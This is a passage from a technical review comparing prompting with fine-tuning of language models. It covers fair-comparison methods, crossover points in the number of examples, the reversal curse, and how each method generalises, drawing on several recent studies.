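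Uzunoglu and colleagues' explanation is that context and weights are alternative places to keep information. If a character's name appears 5,000 tokens earlier in a novel, a model with a long window can look it up, while one with a short window has to predict it from its weights. They prove that a longer context never raises the minimum amount of information that the weights must hold for a given error, because a model with a long context can ignore the additional part and behave exactly like one with a short context. The proof shows that a model can get by with storing less in its weights. Evidence that training makes it store less has to come from the experiments.

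Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion weights with LoRA on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology, and put eight documents before each question. Depending on the run, none, four or all eight of the documents came from the question's subject. Models trained with more documents from the question's subject answered better when the test prompt included supporting documents, but worse when it included none, and they more often followed documents that supported a wrong answer. Models kept more of their accuracy without documents when only the feed-forward networks were trained, while training only the attention matrices made them better at using helpful documents and easier to mislead.

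The same shift can occur when the context consists of worked examples. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained very small models on artificial tasks with varying numbers of examples in each training prompt, then tested them with examples that followed a consistent but wrong rule. On simple operations with bits and with strings of letters, models trained with more examples per prompt were more likely to adopt the wrong rule. On arithmetic modulo 10, the number of examples made no difference. The training gradients shrank with more examples only on the tasks where reliance on the prompt grew, which the researchers take as a sign that copying the rule from the prompt had become the easier solution. Their largest model for these tasks had 7.5 million weights, and the largest in the main pretraining experiment had 750 million, so the losses could begin at a quite different training length in commercial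 models.

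## The same examples in the prompt and in training: which does better

Studies comparing prompting with fine-tuning have reached opposite conclusions, largely because the setups they compared differed in more than whether the examples were in the prompt or in training. When researchers keep everything else equal, prompting tends to do better with a few examples and fine-tuning with more.

### What a fair comparison needs

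A fair comparison of prompting and fine-tuning has to start from the same model. Larger models do better on most tasks with either method, so comparing a large prompted model with a small fine-tuned one mixes the effect of size with the effect of the method.

Both methods also need the same examples, including any used to choose settings. If a developer trains on 100 examples and uses another 50 to choose the learning rate, fine-tuning has used 150, so the prompted model should get the same 150.

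Either method can look poor if its settings aren't tuned. The main settings are the learning rate and number of epochs for fine-tuning, and the number, order and layout of the examples for prompting.

Finally, the score has to mean the same thing for prompting and fine-tuning. Accuracy on new questions does, provided the same program reads the answers. Loss is less clearly comparable. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, point out that a prompted model has unchanged weights and a long prompt, while a fine-tuned model has new weights and no prompt, so a difference in their losses can have several causes. In their experiments, the loss also fell on strings that broke the rules the model was supposed to learn.

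*When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) compares putting examples in the prompt with training on them by measuring how many bits the examples cut from the model's loss on new questions. Raising the probability of the right answer from one eighth to one half reduces the loss by two bits, whether the model saw the examples in the prompt or in training. This is a sound way to compare how well two models predict answers, but a weaker test of whether they have learned a rule, because a model can reduce its loss by many bits just by learning roughly what the answers look like.

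### Unequal comparisons

An influential early comparison, *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022), strongly favored fine-tuning. Liu, Tam and colleagues trained T0, a model with 11 billion weights, on 20 to 70 examples of each of nine tasks. T0 reached 72.4% accuracy, against 66.6% for the much larger GPT-3 with examples in its prompt. Their method, (IA)³, freezes the model and learns only a few vectors that scale its internal values up or down. They also added terms to the loss that lower the probability of wrong answers.

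But T0 already scored 66.9% without examples, about the same as GPT-3 with examples, because its developers had trained it on a large mixture of other tasks written as prompts. Training on the new examples added 5.5 points. Liu and colleagues could not measure what the same examples would have added in T0's prompt, because adding examples there lowered its score. They copied GPT-3's scores from Brown and colleagues, who had not published their example sets, so the two models' examples also differed. The result is useful to anyone choosing between these two models, but it can't show whether the same examples help more in the prompt or in training.

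The comparison of computation has the same problem. Liu and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 needs over 1,000 times as much computation per answer as the trained T0. A factor of about 40 comes from the 41 examples in a typical prompt, a factor of 16 from GPT-3's size, and a factor of 2 from T0's design, in which each token passes through only half of the model. If the models had the same size and design, only the factor of 40 would remain, and caching the examples would remove most of that.

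Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, objected to comparisons of this kind, including one in which Si and colleagues tested prompted GPT-3 against a trained model 500 times smaller. They used seven OPT models, with 125 million to 30 billion weights, and gave both methods 16 examples. The tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another and whether two questions mean the same. To account for chance, they drew 10 sets of examples and tried up to three prompt wordings. The two methods scored about the same on new cases from the same datasets. Both mostly failed on the question pairs, where only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models did better than always giving the more common answer.

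Their comparison used the same model and number of examples for both methods but did not control the settings. The researchers trained all the models for 40 epochs at one learning rate, saved each model at several stages, and for their main results kept the stage that scored best on the evaluation data. Prompting offers no such choice. They showed that 50 labelled cases would be enough to choose a stage, but that is about three times the 16 they trained on. The choice mattered on the harder test sets, whose cases differ systematically from the training examples. When they chose the stage by its accuracy on ordinary cases instead, fine-tuning led by 8 to 12 points at 6.7 and 13 billion weights, and the methods were level at 30 billion.

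Other studies favored prompting by fine-tuning for too few epochs. Ghosh and colleagues list one that trained for a single epoch and another for two to five. In their own experiments, the median best number of epochs was 7.5 for the Llama 2 models and 37 for the Llama 3 models.

Some recent comparisons are still unequal. *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues, November 2026) tested Gemma 3 1B on questions such as where the lake is when someone walks south along its east shore. The model answered 11.4% correctly with 16 examples in the prompt, 20.0% with 400 and 100% after fine-tuning. But training used about 4,500 of the benchmark's 5,760 questions, 11 times as many as the longest prompt. The benchmark also has only 96 distinct combinations of template and directions, each repeated with 60 combinations of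 pronoun and verb, so the training set contained about 47 versions of nearly every test question. The researchers searched for the best learning rate, batch size and number of epochs but tried only two prompt sizes. The experiment shows that this small model could make little use of 400 examples in its prompt, but not how well it would have done after training on 400.

### Thirty examples and a hundred and fifty

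Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, make a more balanced comparison in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025). They tested Google's open Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights on 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that was difficult for the models of 2022. The tasks include deciding whether a list of steps and turns leads back to the starting point and supplying the closing brackets of a sequence.

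The researchers set aside 100 questions per task for testing, which left 150 examples on all but three tasks. They compared fine-tuning, prompting and a combination in which the model trains on prompts that contain examples and gets examples in the prompt again when it answers. The table shows average accuracy in percent over five runs.

| Method | Examples available | 2B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
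| Fine-tuning | 30 | 27.3 | 52.8 | 62.6 |
| Prompting | 30 | 37.2 | 57.1 | 64.6 |
| Combination | 30 | 55.3 | 68.7 | 72.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 150 | 50.7 | 69.7 | 72.6 |
| Prompting | 150 | 37.6 | 56.6 | 64.2 |
| Combination | 150 | 67.5 | 78.7 | 81.8 |

Prompting had saturated by 30 examples at every model size, while fine-tuning gained another 10 to 23 points. If accuracy changed by the same amount with each doubling of the examples, fine-tuning would overtake prompting at about 60 examples for the 2B model, 45 for the 9B model and 40 for the 27B model. These are averages over very different tasks, and the crossover on a single task could be far from them.

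Each prompting score is the best from prompts with 1, 3, 5, 10, 15, 30 or 100 examples. Bornschein and colleagues chose the training settings without looking at any test questions, but they do not say which data they used to pick the best prompt size. If they picked it by test score, prompting had an advantage. A score on 100 questions has a standard error of almost 5 points, so the best of six or seven sizes could look a point or more better than it is, even after averaging five runs. That might account for prompting's two-point lead on the 27B model with 30 examples, but not its ten-point lead on the 2B model. With 150 examples, fine-tuning won by 8 to 13 points despite any such advantage.

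The settings may also have held fine-tuning back. When all tasks shared the same settings, plain fine-tuning of all three models worked best at 15 epochs, the most the researchers tried. They also repeated the 9B experiments with LoRA at rank 16 and a different training algorithm. With 30 examples, this raised fine-tuning from 52.8% to 59.1%, slightly above prompting's 57.1%. Fine-tuning the 9B model therefore overtakes prompting at about 45 examples with the original training setup and at 30 or fewer with the new one. With 150 examples, the change made almost no difference.

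### What prompting leaves unused

It may seem odd that training can get more out of examples that the model could simply read. Chlon and Huang give an exact account of this for any model. Averaged over questions, the bits that examples save are:

```
bits saved  =  information kept about the question  +  prior repair  −  decoding loss
```

Prior repair is the benefit of correcting the model's general expectations, such as which kinds of answer are possible. Examples can provide this benefit even when they carry no information about a particular question, which fits Min and colleagues' finding that examples with random labels still help. Decoding loss is how much worse the model predicts than the information it has would allow.

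While the examples fit into the context window, a transformer keeps all of them, so the first term of the loss is zero. Fine-tuning on the same examples can then improve on prompting by at most the prompted model's decoding loss. Chlon and Huang put this loss at 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token or more in GPT-2, an old and small model. Gemma 2 also seems to have had a large decoding loss, because its scores stayed flat with more examples in the prompt, while training on examples from the same sets raised its accuracy considerably. If a model used its prompt perfectly, fine-tuning would not overtake prompting while the examples fit.

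Some of the loss is specific to Gemma 2. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger Google model, rose from 72.8% to 76.6% with prompting alone as the available examples increased from 30 to 150.

### Training on prompts that contain examples

The combined method had the highest score at all three sizes and with both numbers of examples. For the bank's messages, each training text would look like a 3-shot prompt with the last label filled in. Earlier researchers trained models on prompts from many tasks to make them better at using examples on new tasks, whereas Bornschein and colleagues train on the one task the model will later perform.

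Their procedure also chooses the learning rate and the number of epochs without a separate validation set:

1. Put the examples in random order and take the next one.
2. Draw up to K examples at random from those already used, and place them before the new question.
3. Let the model predict the answer, and record how well it did.
4. Take E training steps. Each uses the new example with a fresh draw of earlier ones in front of it and counts the loss on every answer in the prompt.
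5. Go back to step 1 until no examples are left, then average the recorded results.

The model predicts each answer before training on it, so every example serves first as a test question and then as training material. Statisticians call this prequential evaluation. Bornschein and colleagues ran the procedure for 15 combinations of learning rate and E, and kept the model from the run with the best average. This also saves computation, because the prequential score takes one prediction per example, while testing on the held-out questions often took half to two thirds of the total running time in their experiments.

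The average includes predictions from the beginning of the run, when the model has seen almost no examples, so it understates the final accuracy. For plain fine-tuning of the 2B model, the average was 35.2%, while the finished model scored 50.7% on the test questions. The average could also favor settings that learn quickly at first over settings that end up better. Still, using it to choose settings separately for each task beat the best single setting for all tasks by 4 to 10 points for plain fine-tuning with 150 examples, even though the researchers had used test scores to find that single setting.

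The procedure suits the combined method better than plain fine-tuning. As printed, it trains on each example when the example arrives and later reuses it only as context. Plain fine-tuning uses no context, so if it followed the same steps, it would never return to an early example. This may be why plain fine-tuning of the 9B model, with one setting for all tasks and 150 examples, scored 60.2% with this procedure and 68.1% with ordinary shuffled training. The combined method scored 77.7% and 78.7%, respectively. Each of its training steps also covers all the answers in the prompt instead of one, so it gets more training from the same number of steps. These differences could explain part of its lead, but with shuffled training the lead is still about 10 points.

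The combined method needs few examples in the prompt. On eight of the tasks, the first example raised accuracy the most, and accuracy leveled off or fell after about five. Each answer therefore takes much less compute than with a long prompt, though more than with plain fine-tuning.

How well training with examples in the prompt works may depend on which examples are used. Bornschein and colleagues drew them at random. *Contrast Matters* (2026) tests this kind of training with four open models on translation, writing database queries, and turning sentences in several languages into formal commands. Models trained with random examples gained little from closely related ones at test time. Models trained with similar examples did worse on questions without close matches and more often copied an answer from the prompt. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples, both within a prompt and across training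 batches, avoided both problems.

Bornschein and colleagues repeated part of their work on five of the tasks with Qwen3 models and a different training algorithm, and report the same pattern. One of their examples, judging whether statements about sport are plausible, is weak evidence. The 1.7B model scored 58% using the combined method with 100 examples, while a 30B model scored about 47% with prompting alone. The answers are yes or no, so 47% is worse than guessing, and the larger model probably struggled with the form of the task rather than its content.

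### Learning an artificial grammar

A model's original training data may have included the questions of a public benchmark, which can help one method more than the other. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this by inventing languages. Each has a grammar in which a top symbol is replaced by two or three lower symbols, these are replaced by others, and the lowest ones become short runs of digits such as "3 1" or "1 2 3". At each step, the generator picks between two rules with equal probability. The strings are about 50 tokens long and have no meaning, so a model can learn only their structure.

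The researchers gave 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, between 1 and 1,024 strings from a language, without instructions, either as a prompt or as training data. They then measured whether each model could tell new valid strings from nearly valid ones. They made the nearly valid strings by adding, deleting or replacing one token in a valid string, and used a parser to check that the result broke the grammar.

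The score is the chance that the model gives a lower loss to a random valid string than to a random invalid one. Suppose two valid strings have losses of 0.5 and 0.9, and two invalid ones have losses of 0.8 and 1.2. Of the four pairs of a valid and an invalid string, the valid string has the lower loss in three, so the score is 0.75. Guessing would score 0.5. Because the score compares losses only within one model and one method, it doesn't matter that prompting and fine-tuning start from different levels of loss.

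| Model family | Prompting, up to 32 strings | Fine-tuning, average over 1 to 1,024 strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Mistral | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Llama 2 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| OPT | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Pythia | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 | 0.59 | 0.88 |

The two columns cover different numbers of strings, so only the spread within each column is informative. Fine-tuning gave similar results in every family, while prompting results varied much more. With enough strings, such as 512, all 18 fine-tuned models scored above 0.99. Scores that close to the maximum can't differ much, which partly explains the similarity.

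Size explains only some of that variation. In the Qwen, Pythia and Llama 2 families, the largest model learned best from the prompt, but Mistral 7B beat Mistral 12B, and Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights beat Llama 2 with 7 billion. The choice of tokens also mattered. When the researchers kept the grammar but replaced the digits with tokens that are rare in the models' original training data, prompting did worst, while fine-tuning results changed less.

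Fine-tuning beat prompting in most models on strings from the language they had learned, and its lead grew with the number of strings. Prompting came close in only a few models, such as Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. The researchers also tested languages made by changing one to five rules of the grammar. On these, the two methods scored about the same, and both did well only on the language with a single changed rule.

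Longer prompts did not close the gap. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B accept up to 128,000 tokens, but their loss on new strings stopped improving well before that and later rose. Repeating the same strings in the prompt, much as training for several epochs repeats them, made prompting worse.

The setup still gives fine-tuning more chances at a high score, because Ghosh and colleagues compared the best of up to 50 epochs with the best of five ways of repeating the prompt. But they did not tune the learning rate, so a full search might have improved fine-tuning further. They tested neither LoRA nor models above 13 billion weights. They expect larger models to do better with both methods, but a large enough model could narrow the gap if prompting results still depend more on the model than fine-tuning results do.

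### What moves the crossover point

The crossover point differs widely between the studies, as the table shows. The results for 151 categories come from Bertsch and colleagues, whose fine-tuning tests appeared earlier, and the rest come from Bornschein and colleagues.

| Task | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking whether a running total is even or odd | Gemma 2 27B | Prompting stays below 2% with up to 300 examples, fine-tuning reaches 100% with about 100 |
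| 23 BIG-Bench Hard tasks | Gemma 2, all sizes | Curves cross at roughly 40 to 60 examples |
| 11 short language tasks | Gemma 2 27B | Level with 50 to 100 examples |
| Sorting requests into 151 categories | Llama 2 7B | Fine-tuning never ahead with equal numbers of examples |
| Translating Kurdish and Bemba into English | Gemma 2 | Fine-tuning slightly worse than prompting |

Which method does better depends most on how new the task is to the model. In the first task, the model reads 20 digits, each 0 or 1, and writes after each one whether the total so far is even or odd. An answer counts only if all 20 words are right, which guessing would achieve about once in a million tries. With 100 examples in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro got about 20% of its answers right. Fine-tuning taught Gemma 2 the procedure with about 100 examples, and the combined method needed about 30.

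Prompting also did badly when the researchers swapped the labels in the task about returning to the starting point, so that "No" meant the route does return. Prompted models kept following the usual meaning, but training could override it. With fewer than 10 examples, plain fine-tuning looked better than the other methods on this task, though only because it was still close to guessing.

At the other extreme, the model already has most of the skill it needs. Gemma 2 could already write English before training on any sentence pairs, and Bornschein and colleagues suggest that training on a few hundred of them slightly disrupted that skill and added little. For translation from English into Kurdish and Bemba, the combined method beat prompting by a small but consistent margin, and extra pairs added little. The 11 short language tasks lie in between. Most are familiar kinds of classification,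 and the 27B model scored 82.6% with fine-tuning and 82.5% with prompting.

With more labels, fine-tuning probably needs more examples to overtake prompting, because prompting keeps gaining from hundreds of examples on such tasks, while fine-tuning has to learn each boundary from a few cases. The evidence is indirect, though. Bertsch and colleagues' fine-tuned model gave scores instead of words, so it couldn't use what it knew about the words in a label such as "card arrival". In Mosbach and colleagues' tests with 16 examples, fine-tuning did better when the model kept its usual output and answered in words, so Bertsch and colleagues may have overestimated how many examples fine-tuning needs to overtake prompting.

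The difference between the methods is smaller for larger models. With 30 examples, prompting's lead over fine-tuning shrank from 10 points for Gemma 2 2B to 2 points for the 27B model. With 150 examples, fine-tuning's lead shrank from 13 points to 8. The number of examples at which fine-tuning overtook prompting fell only slightly, from about 60 to 40. Very small models are an exception because some of them hardly learn from a prompt at all, as happened with Gemma 3 1B on the compass questions.

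Poor training settings can delay the crossover or hide it. When all tasks share the same settings, fine-tuning's 8-point lead on the 27B model with 150 examples falls to 2.5 points. The combined method loses less, at most 3 points, so it is the safer choice for someone who can't tune the settings for each task.

A developer can also choose between the two methods by testing them on incoming questions. Chlon and Huang describe a statistical test that compares the bits each method saves on each new question and stops when the evidence is strong enough. In 32 comparisons between prompting and fine-tuning GPT-2, the test picked the better method in 97% of 64,000 simulated streams of questions. When neither method was better, it wrongly picked one in at most 3.3% of streams. For predicting air pressure on a wing section, it chose a trained model in every run with 128 example designs, but with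 32 designs it chose a model that learns in context in two runs out of three.

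## What each way of learning generalises to

The comparisons so far mostly tested models on new questions of the same kind as their examples. Models can also be tested on questions whose answers follow from the examples but are not stated in them, such as when a question reverses a stated fact or requires combining two separate facts. The gap between prompting and fine-tuning can be much wider on these questions, and which method does better depends largely on the kind of question.

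### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) trained GPT-3 on one-sentence facts about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty people appeared only with the name first and thirty only with the description first. Another thirty appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed. Each fact came in 30 wordings. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of the largest GPT-3 on wordings it had not trained on.

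| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50.0 is low partly because an answer had to match exactly, which is harder for a description than for a name. The zeros are real failures, because when given a description, the model assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Other training settings, Llama models and a larger dataset of 40,000 documents gave the same result.

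When Berglund and colleagues put the fact in the prompt instead, GPT-3 models of four sizes reversed it 97 to 100% of the time. The test was easy because each prompt contained the relevant fact and three solved examples, so the model had little to do but copy.

*The Reversal Curse* also tested whether GPT-4 could reverse facts about real people. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent correctly 79% of the time, but when given the parents from those correct answers, it named the child only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence because the researchers didn't know the order in which GPT-4's training text stated these facts.

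*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that reversing a sentence correctly can take more than swapping its ends. The reverse of "birds include eagles" is "eagles are a type of bird". For the bank, the reverse of sorting messages would be writing a typical message for a given label. A fine-tuned model could probably write one for "card arrival", because the label has a plain meaning, but the reversal curse suggests that training would have taught it little about how this bank's customers phrase such messages.

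### Why training stores a fact in one direction

The arithmetic of a training step makes the failure less surprising. Take a model with a single weight matrix, starting at zero, in which each name and each description has its own input vector containing a single 1. A step multiplies the error by the input vector, so training on "Barrington, then the director" at a learning rate of 0.1 changes only the column for Barrington:

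```
                          input: Barrington    input: the director
score for Barrington           −0.05                   0
score for the director         +0.05                   0
```

A question that starts from the description uses the second column, which is still zero, so every name gets the same score. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified transformer. In a real model the vectors overlap, so training in one direction could help a little in the other, but Berglund and colleagues detected no such help.

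When the fact is in the prompt, the model can use attention to look up the name, which it can't do when it learned the fact in training. An attention head can match the description in the question with the one in the fact and retrieve the name that came before it, much as an induction head finds an earlier label.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found the same failure in Gemma 3 4B, which scored near 0% on reversals after ordinary training. They then trained it on each sentence preceded by a copy with some words blanked out. When the name was blanked out, the model read the description before it had to produce the name. This raised accuracy on reversed questions about the invented celebrities to 45.0%. BERT-Large, which reads in both directions and trains by filling in blanks, reached 86.4%. When the researchers never blanked out the name,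 both models scored 0%. A model seems to learn a fact in a given direction only if training makes it produce the answer in that direction.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also argue that the cured models store the two directions as separate entries. The internal vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier could not distinguish fact-and-reverse pairs from certain other pairs of facts. The distance alone proves little, because they recorded each vector just before the model answered, and the two directions have different answers. The classifier result is better evidence, although the classifier could have detected only a linear relationship.

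Developers can also add the missing direction to the training data. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained on every text forwards and backwards, keeping chosen parts, such as names, in their normal order. They note that even trillions of tokens of ordinary text don't remove the problem, because most facts appear rarely.

### Invented facts on Gemini 1.5 Flash

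In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on a set of statements or put the same statements into its prompt. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to a correct statement and to several wrong ones.

On Berglund and colleagues' celebrity dataset, the prompted model scored nearly 100% on reversals even with the entire dataset in its prompt, which is a much harder test than giving it one fact at a time. The fine-tuned model scored near zero, worse than the roughly 25% expected from guessing, because it always preferred names it had produced in training, whatever the description. Its score therefore reflects both a failure to learn the reversed facts and a strong bias toward familiar answers.

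Two smaller datasets used nonsense words. In the first, the model read a hundred comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to judge the reverse, that glon are less dangerous than femp. Prompting again did better than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin. In the second, the model read pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." and had to conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance, perhaps because the words in some valid conclusions are already associated in the training text, but prompting did much better.

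The largest dataset was a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, and their properties. Lampinen and colleagues based its structure on the real world but replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words. They spread the facts over 2,200 short articles. The table uses ordinary words in place of the invented ones.

| Test | Facts in the articles | Statement to judge | Result |
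|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Dogs are a type of mammal | The same fact in other words | Prompting somewhat ahead |
| Reversal | Dogs are a type of mammal | Mammals include dogs | Prompting well ahead, training above chance |
| Syllogism | Dogs are mammals, mammals are warm-blooded | Dogs are warm-blooded | Prompting well ahead |
| Held-out category | Only that dogs are a type of mammal | Anything else that follows about dogs | Hard for both, prompting hardly better |

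Fine-tuning alone got some reversals right in this dataset, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that other facts gave the model a second way to reach the answer. If the articles say that birds include eagles and also that eagles have wings, the model can connect eagles with birds without reversing the first sentence. The articles state only one fact about each held-out category, which removes most of these indirect connections. Even prompting gained little on those categories, which suggests that some of its success on the other tests also came from related facts.

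The advantage of prompting also depends on the model and the names used. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, prompting did worse than plain fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. When the researchers gave the celebrities nonsense names, the larger model's prompting score fell considerably. For the largest datasets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt because longer prompts interfered with the model's answers. Prompting still did well there, with far less text than fine-tuning had.

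The results were different for learning a procedure. Lampinen and colleagues invented an operation on formulas that resembles taking a derivative. It turns a term c·xᵉ into (c + e)·xᵉ⁺², so 3x⁴ becomes 7x⁶, with further rules for other functions and for combining them. With few examples, prompting scored higher than fine-tuning, but its score barely changed as they added more, while fine-tuning kept improving. Combinations of functions missing from the examples were no harder than those the examples included.

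### Adding the model's own inferences to the training data

Since Gemini could draw these conclusions from a prompt, Lampinen and colleagues had a model write them down and then trained on them along with the original statements. They generated the additions in two ways:

1. Sentence by sentence, a model wrote rewordings and reversals. The instructions showed it, for example, that "trillips are taller than zax" implies that zax are shorter than trillips.
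2. With the full dataset in the prompt, a model took one document at a time and spelled out what followed from it in combination with the others.

Fine-tuning on the enlarged data did about as well as prompting on the celebrity reversals and better than prompting in many of the other tests. It moves the extra computation from answering to training: the long prompt has to be run once per document, but later questions need no added text.

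The added sentences worked best as separate training examples. Lampinen and colleagues argue that after one version of a fact, the next version in the same document is easy to predict, so the error is small and the weights hardly change. In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) found a strong form of this effect using 75 invented news items with questions about their consequences. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y)·y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen2.5 models with at least 3 billion weights answered well with the news in the prompt and poorly after plain fine-tuning on it. Training on questions and answers about the news helped, but putting the news before them in the training text removed almost all the benefit.

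It is less clear what models learn from the added inferences. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, repeated the hierarchy test on the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, with two separate sets of invented categories. They trained the model on the facts from both sets but added generated inferences for only one. This time the model had to list every valid answer to a question, which is harder than choosing between given statements.

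On the set with added inferences, the model improved on strict reversals, which are those that no other chain of facts could settle. Chaudhry and colleagues think the added text probably contained the test questions. On the other set, the fine-tuned model was no better than one trained without additions. The method taught the model particular conclusions without making it better at reversing facts.

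Chaudhry and colleagues then rewarded the model for correct answers reached after long written reasoning. The gains carried over to the second set, where the model became much better at questions that require linking several facts. It came close to prompting on syllogisms but remained well below it on strict reversals. In one published example, the model had to name a free-diver from a description. It proposes one name after another and recalls what each person did, which is the direction it learned in training, until a description fits. This method fails if the right name never comes up or if the model misremembers a description. Plain fine-tuning failed on these questions even with 16 attempts.

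### Two numbers and a hidden line

A classification task like the bank's doesn't depend on reversing facts. *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests both methods on a very simple classification task. Each input is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the answer is one of two meaningless labels, "Baz" or "Rud". When the pairs are plotted as points on a square grid, a hidden straight line separates the labels. If the line is at 45 degrees, the label depends on which number is larger. At 0 or 90 degrees it depends on only one of the numbers, and at any other angle it requires weighing both.

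Llama 3 8B received up to 200 examples per label, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. Both methods used the same examples in the same order, and fine-tuning restarted from the original model for each number of examples. There are only 10,000 possible pairs, so the researchers could test them all and draw the model's answers as a map. Accuracy rose at about the same rate with both methods and ended at a similar level. The fine-tuned model was more confident in its answers.

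The maps differed, especially with few examples. The prompted model tended to reuse numbers it had seen, so if an example beginning with 37 was labelled "Baz", the model was likely to label other pairs beginning with 37 "Baz" too. It also tended to compare the two numbers even when the rule was not a comparison. The line that best fitted its answers was shifted toward 45 degrees, so it was steeper than a true line at 30 degrees and flatter than one at 60 degrees. The fine-tuned model also learned lines at 0, 45 and 90 degrees more easily than others, but its answers were less biased toward 45 degrees.

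Label order could override the numbers altogether. When the labels in the prompt strictly alternated between the first and the second, the model gave the first label to every pair it was asked to label, because that label came next in the pattern. It did this even for pairs that the prompt listed with the second label. Since the classes were balanced, its accuracy was at chance. A repeating pattern of eight labels had little or no effect. Balancing a prompt by alternating two labels therefore risks teaching the model the alternation.

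The habits of comparing numbers and reusing seen values also appeared in Qwen3 8B and in the 12- and 27-billion-weight versions of Gemma 3, although several newer and larger models learned the task less well than Llama 3 8B. The habits were weaker when the researchers replaced the numbers with adjectives ordered from "abysmal" to "amazing". Confavreux and colleagues attribute them to the text the models originally trained on, where comparing two numbers and continuing a pattern are common. A fine-tuned model starts with some of the same habits, but fine-tuning can weaken them, as it did when Bornschein and colleagues swapped the meanings of "Yes" and "No".

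### How fine-tuning collapses representations

Confavreux and colleagues also compared what happened inside the model. For every one of the 10,000 pairs, they recorded the vector at the last token in each layer. They then computed the cosine similarity of every two vectors, which measures whether they point the same way regardless of length:

```
cosine similarity of u and v  =  (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

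(3, 4) and (4, 3):      24 / 25   =   0.96     nearly the same direction
(3, 4) and (4, −3):      0 / 25   =   0        unrelated
(3, 4) and (−3, −4):   −25 / 25   =  −1        opposite
```

Each layer gives a 10,000 by 10,000 table of similarities. If the model represents the individual numbers, the similarities vary widely. If it represents only each pair's label, they cluster near 1 between pairs with the same label and near −1 between pairs with different labels.

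In the early layers, the tables for the prompted and fine-tuned models looked alike. By the middle layers of the fine-tuned model, the vectors had gathered in two opposite directions, one for each label, which the researchers call representation collapse. The prompted model's vectors stayed varied through all its layers, although those for pairs used as examples in its prompt were more alike than those for other pairs, whatever their label.

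The collapse deepened with more training, even after accuracy had stopped rising. LoRA reduced it, but the table still looked much more like the one for full fine-tuning than the one for prompting. Qwen3 8B showed the same pattern. The collapse remained when the researchers froze the stored token vectors that the model uses to choose its output, so changes to those vectors could not be its only cause.

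Confavreux and colleagues suggest that collapse may explain why fine-tuning generalises worse in other studies. This is plausible, because a vector that holds only "Baz" can't help answer another question about the same two numbers. But their own task doesn't test this explanation, because fine-tuning generalised as well as prompting and they asked no second question about the pairs. They also looked only at the last token, where a model trained to give one of two labels needs to hold little else. The numbers may still be represented at earlier positions.

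### From the same problem to an unrelated one

If collapse or memorised wording limits fine-tuning, its gains should shrink as questions become less like the examples. To measure this, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, on 64 programming problems and four sets of increasingly different variants. The prompted model saw one solved problem, which matched the test question. Supervised fine-tuning used written solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions and was rewarded when they passed the tests.

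The comparison uses versions of the trained models that solved about 60% of the original problems, so that it measures how far learning spread rather than how much each model had memorised. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed all tests.

| Test problem | No example | Matching example in the prompt | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 26 | 65 | 61 | 60 |
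| Same problem, answer in C++ instead of Python | 24 | 57 | 41 | 54 |
| Same task inside a new story | 29 | 63 | 31 | 38 |
| Different problem, same kind of algorithm | 24 | 17 | 19 | 33 |
| Unrelated problem | 22 | 10 | 22 | 35 |

A solved example in the prompt helped with any retelling of the same problem but hurt on different problems. Fine-tuning on written solutions lost nearly all its gain when the story changed. After the model was trained on Python solutions, its C++ programs failed to compile 17.6% of the time, compared with 5.5% after reinforcement learning. The rate was 6.8% after training on correct solutions the model had written itself, so copying someone else's Python seems to have caused many of the failures.

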